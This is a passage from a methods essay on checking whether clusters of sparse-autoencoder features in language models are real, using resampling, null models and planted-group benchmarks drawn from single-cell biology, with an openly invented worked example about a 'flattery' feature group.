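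Researchers may also have to repeat earlier checks in the table. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, recommend treating the unit of explanation as a hypothesis, and they prefer repeated questioning to a "static checklist". If an ablation shows that half of a group produces the group's entire effect, that half is a new group, and researchers have to run the earlier checks on it separately.

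### Resampling cells and texts

Single-cell biologists have a similar problem. They measure which genes are active in each of thousands of cells, cluster the cells and interpret the clusters as cell types. Leiden is the most widely used algorithm for this, according to *Cytocipher determines significantly different populations of cells in single-cell RNA-seq data* (Balderson, Piper and colleagues, 2023). Users often try several resolution settings and keep the one that matches their intuition, according to *CHOIR improves significance-based detection of cell types and states from single-cell data* (Sant, Mucke and Corces, 2024).

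Patterson-Cross, Levine and Menon (2021), in *Selecting single cell clustering parameter values using subsampling-based robustness metrics*, proposed a more systematic procedure called chooseR. At each resolution, they clustered 100 random subsets, each with 80% of the cells. They built a co-assignment matrix, counting for each pair only the runs that included both cells. They used one minus each entry as a distance and computed a silhouette score for each cell:

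$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

Here $a$ is the average distance to the cell's own cluster and $b$ is the average distance to the nearest other cluster. If a cell is grouped with members of its own cluster in 90% of runs and with members of the nearest other cluster in 20%, then $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.8$, so its score is 0.875. Patterson-Cross and colleagues averaged the scores within each cluster. They computed a 95% confidence interval for the median cluster score at each resolution and used the highest lower bound as a threshold. Among the resolutions whose median score is above that threshold, chooseR selects the one with the most clusters.

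On about 11,000 human blood cells, chooseR selected a resolution of 2 for one software pipeline and 1.6 for another. The resulting partitions, with 29 and 30 clusters, agreed well. In a smaller dataset, the selected resolution put two known types of monocyte in one cluster and mixed some T cells with natural killer cells. These mixed clusters had low scores, which showed where the partition needed more work. Patterson-Cross and colleagues note that their rule may slightly over-cluster because it favors a large number of clusters.

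chooseR leaves out some of the cells it clusters. The direct equivalent for features would be to leave out some features, which tests whether unrelated features affect the group. Testing whether the group depends on the texts requires changing the procedure to leave out texts and recompute every similarity. The samples should consist of whole documents, because tokens from the same document are not independent.

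Two random 80% samples share about 80% of their documents, so comparing them can overstate how reliably a group would reappear in new text. Comparing two halves with no documents in common is a harder test. But the halves still contain the same mix of sources, so the researcher should also leave out one source at a time, such as all the code or all the book reviews.

### Testing for over-clustering

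Over-clustering means dividing a single population because of noise, and in biology it can lead to spurious new cell types. Grabski, Street and Irizarry (2023) developed sc-SHC, which tests whether the splits in a hierarchical clustering are statistically significant. Sant and colleagues compared sc-SHC and 13 other methods with their own, CHOIR. CHOIR first divides the data into too many clusters, then trains a classifier to tell neighboring clusters apart. It merges two clusters if the classifier does not do significantly better than classifiers trained on shuffled labels.

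On 25 simulated datasets with a single population, only CHOIR, sc-SHC and one other method consistently avoided over-clustering. Five of the methods never return fewer than two clusters. But sc-SHC sometimes merged distinct populations in more complex simulations, and only CHOIR separated all the cell lines in a mixture of 190 cancer cell lines. CHOIR's developers ran this comparison, so an independent comparison would be more convincing. Still, the sc-SHC results show that a method can avoid false groups but miss real ones.

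Balderson and colleagues also over-cluster first and then merge clusters that don't differ significantly, partly because they found no resolution at which Leiden separated two subtypes of T cell in a blood dataset without also splitting other cell types. *Single-Cell Profiling Defines Transcriptomic Signatures*, a study of immune cells, instead chose one resolution per dataset with a null model. It used the finest clustering whose modularity was at least twice that of 100 shuffled copies. The factor of two is arbitrary, but the rule doesn't depend on how convincing the labels look.

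Significance tests can mislead when researchers use the same data to form clusters and to test whether they differ, a problem *ClusterDE* (Song, Li et al., 2023) calls "double dipping". A clustering algorithm groups similar points even in pure noise, so the clusters will differ in whatever it used to separate them. *Artificial variables help to avoid over-clustering in single-cell RNA sequencing* (DenAdel, Ramseier et al., 2025) controls for this reuse by adding artificial variables to the data.

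A simpler option for feature researchers is to form groups on half of the texts and test them on the other half. This detects groups that come from noise in the first half, but not arbitrary cuts through a real continuum. For example, it wouldn't detect an arbitrary cut in the chain of features for years, because features for early and late years will differ on new texts too.

Evidence of a different kind from the data used to form the groups is even better. Sant and colleagues clustered cells by gene activity, then checked whether neighboring clusters also differed in their surface proteins. For features grouped by co-activation, ablation can provide this kind of evidence.

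### Calibrating the scores on planted groups

No single cutoff for the adjusted Rand index (ARI) works for every graph. Suppose 4,000 features form one group of 2,000 and 100 groups of 20. If a second run keeps the large group but completely scrambles the small ones, the ARI is still 0.99, because the large group contains 99% of the feature pairs that share a group. But the ARI can be low even when every small group stays whole, as with the two best ways to pair up the cliques in the ring. A high value can also come from a test that changed almost nothing, like the 0.944 in *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs*.

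Researchers can find out what a score means for their own procedure by planting groups with known members and trying to recover them. For the graph-clustering steps, the standard tool is the LFR benchmark, which Lancichinetti, Fortunato and Radicchi (2008) introduced in *Benchmark graphs for testing community detection algorithms*. It builds a graph roughly as follows:

1. Draw each node's number of links from a power law, so that most nodes have few links and some have many.
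2. Draw the group sizes from another power law.
3. Put each node in a group large enough for the links it should have inside.
4. Rewire the links until about a share μ of each node's links lead outside its group, without changing its total.

An older benchmark had only 128 nodes in four equal groups, with about 16 links per node. Modularity maximization always found these groups when up to six of a node's links led outside its group. On LFR graphs of 1,000 nodes, it began to fail even when only a small fraction of links led outside the groups (low μ), because it merged small groups. It did worse with 5,000 nodes and better with more links per node. A benchmark used to check feature groups should therefore match the feature graph in size, links per node and range of group sizes.

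The researcher then raises μ step by step and records how well the runs agree with each other and with the planted groups. Lancichinetti and Fortunato found that runs of a fast greedy algorithm can agree on a wrong partition. If this happens on the graphs with planted groups, agreement between runs on the real graph is weak evidence that its groups are real.

The LFR benchmark starts from a finished graph, so it can't test the dictionary or the similarity measure. To test those, the researcher has to build known groups into the activations. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides synthetic activations with 16,384 known features, 10,880 of which form 128 trees of 85 features each. Each child fires only when its parent does, and siblings never fire together.

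These trees can serve as planted groups. To plant groups whose members tend to fire together, the researcher can adapt the benchmark's method for correlated features and let feature $i$ fire when

$$\lambda\,\varepsilon + \sqrt{1-\lambda^2}\;\eta_i > \tau_i$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is a normally distributed random number shared by the whole group, and $\eta_i$ is a separate one for each feature. The threshold $\tau_i$ determines how often the feature fires, and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, determines how strongly the group's features tend to fire together. Keeping $\varepsilon$ fixed over a run of samples imitates a document about one topic.

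The test should include training an SAE on the synthetic activations. Korznikov and colleagues planted 3,200 features in 100-dimensional activations and found that three types of SAE explained 67 to 73% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. A researcher who clustered the true features directly would miss this problem. Synthetic activations also satisfy the SAE's assumptions by design, so failing to recover the groups is more informative than recovering them.

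Balderson and colleagues split known cell types at random into three subgroups and checked whether their method correctly found no difference between subgroups of the same type. Feature researchers could use the same test to partly calibrate a merging rule on real data.

The scores need checking too. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, computed several measures of SAE quality five times on the same SAE with different seeds. If $s$ is the standard deviation of the five results, two single-run scores have to differ by about $3.9s$ before the difference is reliable at the 95% level. Low noise isn't enough to make a measure trustworthy, though. One measure tests whether ablating the features for one category harms a classifier for that category more than classifiers for others. One version of it varied by only about 3% between seeds, but its scores got worse as the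 SAEs trained.

### An invented example: the "flattery" group

In this invented example, a researcher clusters 16,384 features of a chat model with the Leiden algorithm, using the phi coefficient to measure how strongly two features tend to fire in the same replies. One of the 600 groups has 40 features, and a language model labels it "flattery". The researcher claims that the chat model uses these features together to flatter users, and predicts that switching them off will reduce unearned praise for weak essays and agreement with false statements, but not praise for good essays. The researcher sets aside half of the replies for later tests.

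On synthetic data with planted groups of similar size and density, 95% of the correctly recovered groups have a median overlap between seeds above 0.65, compared with only 4% of the groups found in data without planted groups. A cutoff of 0.8 for membership rate keeps most true members and few others. The researcher adopts both cutoffs for this procedure.

Over 100 clustering seeds, the group's counterpart typically has 40 features, 35 of them from the original group, so the overlap is 35/45 = 0.78. Removing six features for thanks and greetings, which have membership rates between 0.1 and 0.3, leaves 34. As γ varies from half to twice its original value, 31 of these stay together, while three features for exclamation marks leave. Below that range, the group merges into a group of 160 politeness features, and above it, the group splits.

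Another algorithm, Infomap, keeps all 31 features together. Comparing them by their effects on the output separates four that promote phrases such as "you're right". Cosine similarity scatters the group. The researcher reports this but doesn't drop any features because of it, having decided in advance that the claim doesn't require similar directions. The remaining 27 stay together on random halves of the replies, but two separate from the group when the researcher excludes book reviews from one website, which leaves a core of 25. With a membership cutoff of 0.7 the core would have 28 features, and with 0.9 it would have 22.

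In the held-out replies, the average phi within the core is 0.31. The researcher repeats the full procedure on 199 shuffled copies that keep each feature's firing rate and the number of active features in each reply. No group of similar size in any copy has an average phi above 0.12, so p = 1/200 = 0.005. But clustering by the words in the replies alone puts 17 of the 25 features in one group. Much of the co-activation may therefore only reflect which words occur together.

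Five dictionaries trained with new seeds contain matches for 14 of the 25 features on average. The researcher clusters each dictionary separately and compares the groups' summed activations. In four dictionaries, one group's activation correlates with the core's at 0.76 to 0.84, while random groups of the same size and firing rate stay below 0.35. In the fifth, the praise features split into two groups, and the best correlation is 0.43. The pattern of activity usually recurs across seeds, but not with exactly the same features.

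Finally, the researcher switches off different sets of features:

| Features switched off | Unearned praise for weak essays | Agreement with false statements | Praise for good essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 44% | 91% |
| Core of 25 | 38% | 43% | 87% |
| Original 40 | 37% | 41% | 80% |
| The 15 dropped features | 61% | 42% | 84% |
| Strongest core feature | 50% | 44% | 90% |
| Strongest core feature and 24 random ones | 49% | 44% | 89% |
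| 25 random features | 61% | 44% | 90% |
| Rival group of 28, sharing 21 with the core | 39% | 43% | 87% |

The core has almost the same effect on unearned praise as the original group and less effect on praise for good essays. One feature produces half of the effect, but the other 24 add about 11 percentage points more than random features do. The rival group works about as well, so the experiment doesn't establish exactly which features belong in the group. Agreement with false statements barely changes, so "flattery" is too broad a label.

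The researcher ends with the narrower claim that, at this layer, a core of about 25 features contributes to unearned praise for users' writing, and that similar groups appear in four of five other dictionaries.

### Objections

The full set of checks takes a lot of computation, but some of them need fewer runs than one might expect. chooseR selected the same resolution for the blood cells with 20, 50 or 100 runs, but a different one when each run used only 20% of the cells. scDrug, a tool that predicts how cells respond to drugs, computes chooseR's score from five runs.

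Five runs are too few to judge individual members. A feature that joins a group half the time has a 1 in 32 chance of joining in all five, so among 40 such features, about one would look like a permanent member. With 20 runs, the chance that such a feature joins every time falls to about one in a million. Retraining dictionaries takes far more compute, and a researcher without that compute can limit the claim to one dictionary.

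Testing many groups and reporting the best can also produce false positives, whereas requiring one group to pass several checks makes a false claim harder to sustain. If none of 600 groups were real, about 30 would still have p-values below 0.05. Comparing a group with the densest similar-sized group in each shuffled copy corrects for this, because each copy has the same opportunity to produce a dense group by chance. Settings chosen after seeing the results are harder to correct for, so researchers should fix the claim and cutoffs in advance and leave some texts unused until the end.

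Strict checks can also discard real groups that are weak. *Community detection algorithms* (2009) notes that random variation in the links can make planted groups impossible to detect, because the graph then looks like a random one. Researchers can estimate this risk by calibrating the procedure on planted groups. If it recovers 90% of planted groups of a given strength, failing to find a proposed group of that strength is evidence that the group doesn't exist. If it recovers only 20%, the researcher should report the group as "not detected" rather than nonexistent.

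A cutoff on membership rates can exclude features that belong to more than one group. For example, a feature that belongs equally to a praise group and a book-review group might join each in half the runs, so a cutoff of 0.8 would remove it from both. Reporting the rates themselves avoids this loss. *Statistical significance of cluster membership for unsupervised evaluation of cell identities* similarly estimates the probability that each cell belongs to its assigned cluster. Researchers can also use algorithms that allow overlap and calibrate them on the version of the LFR benchmark with overlapping groups, described in *Community detection in graphs*.
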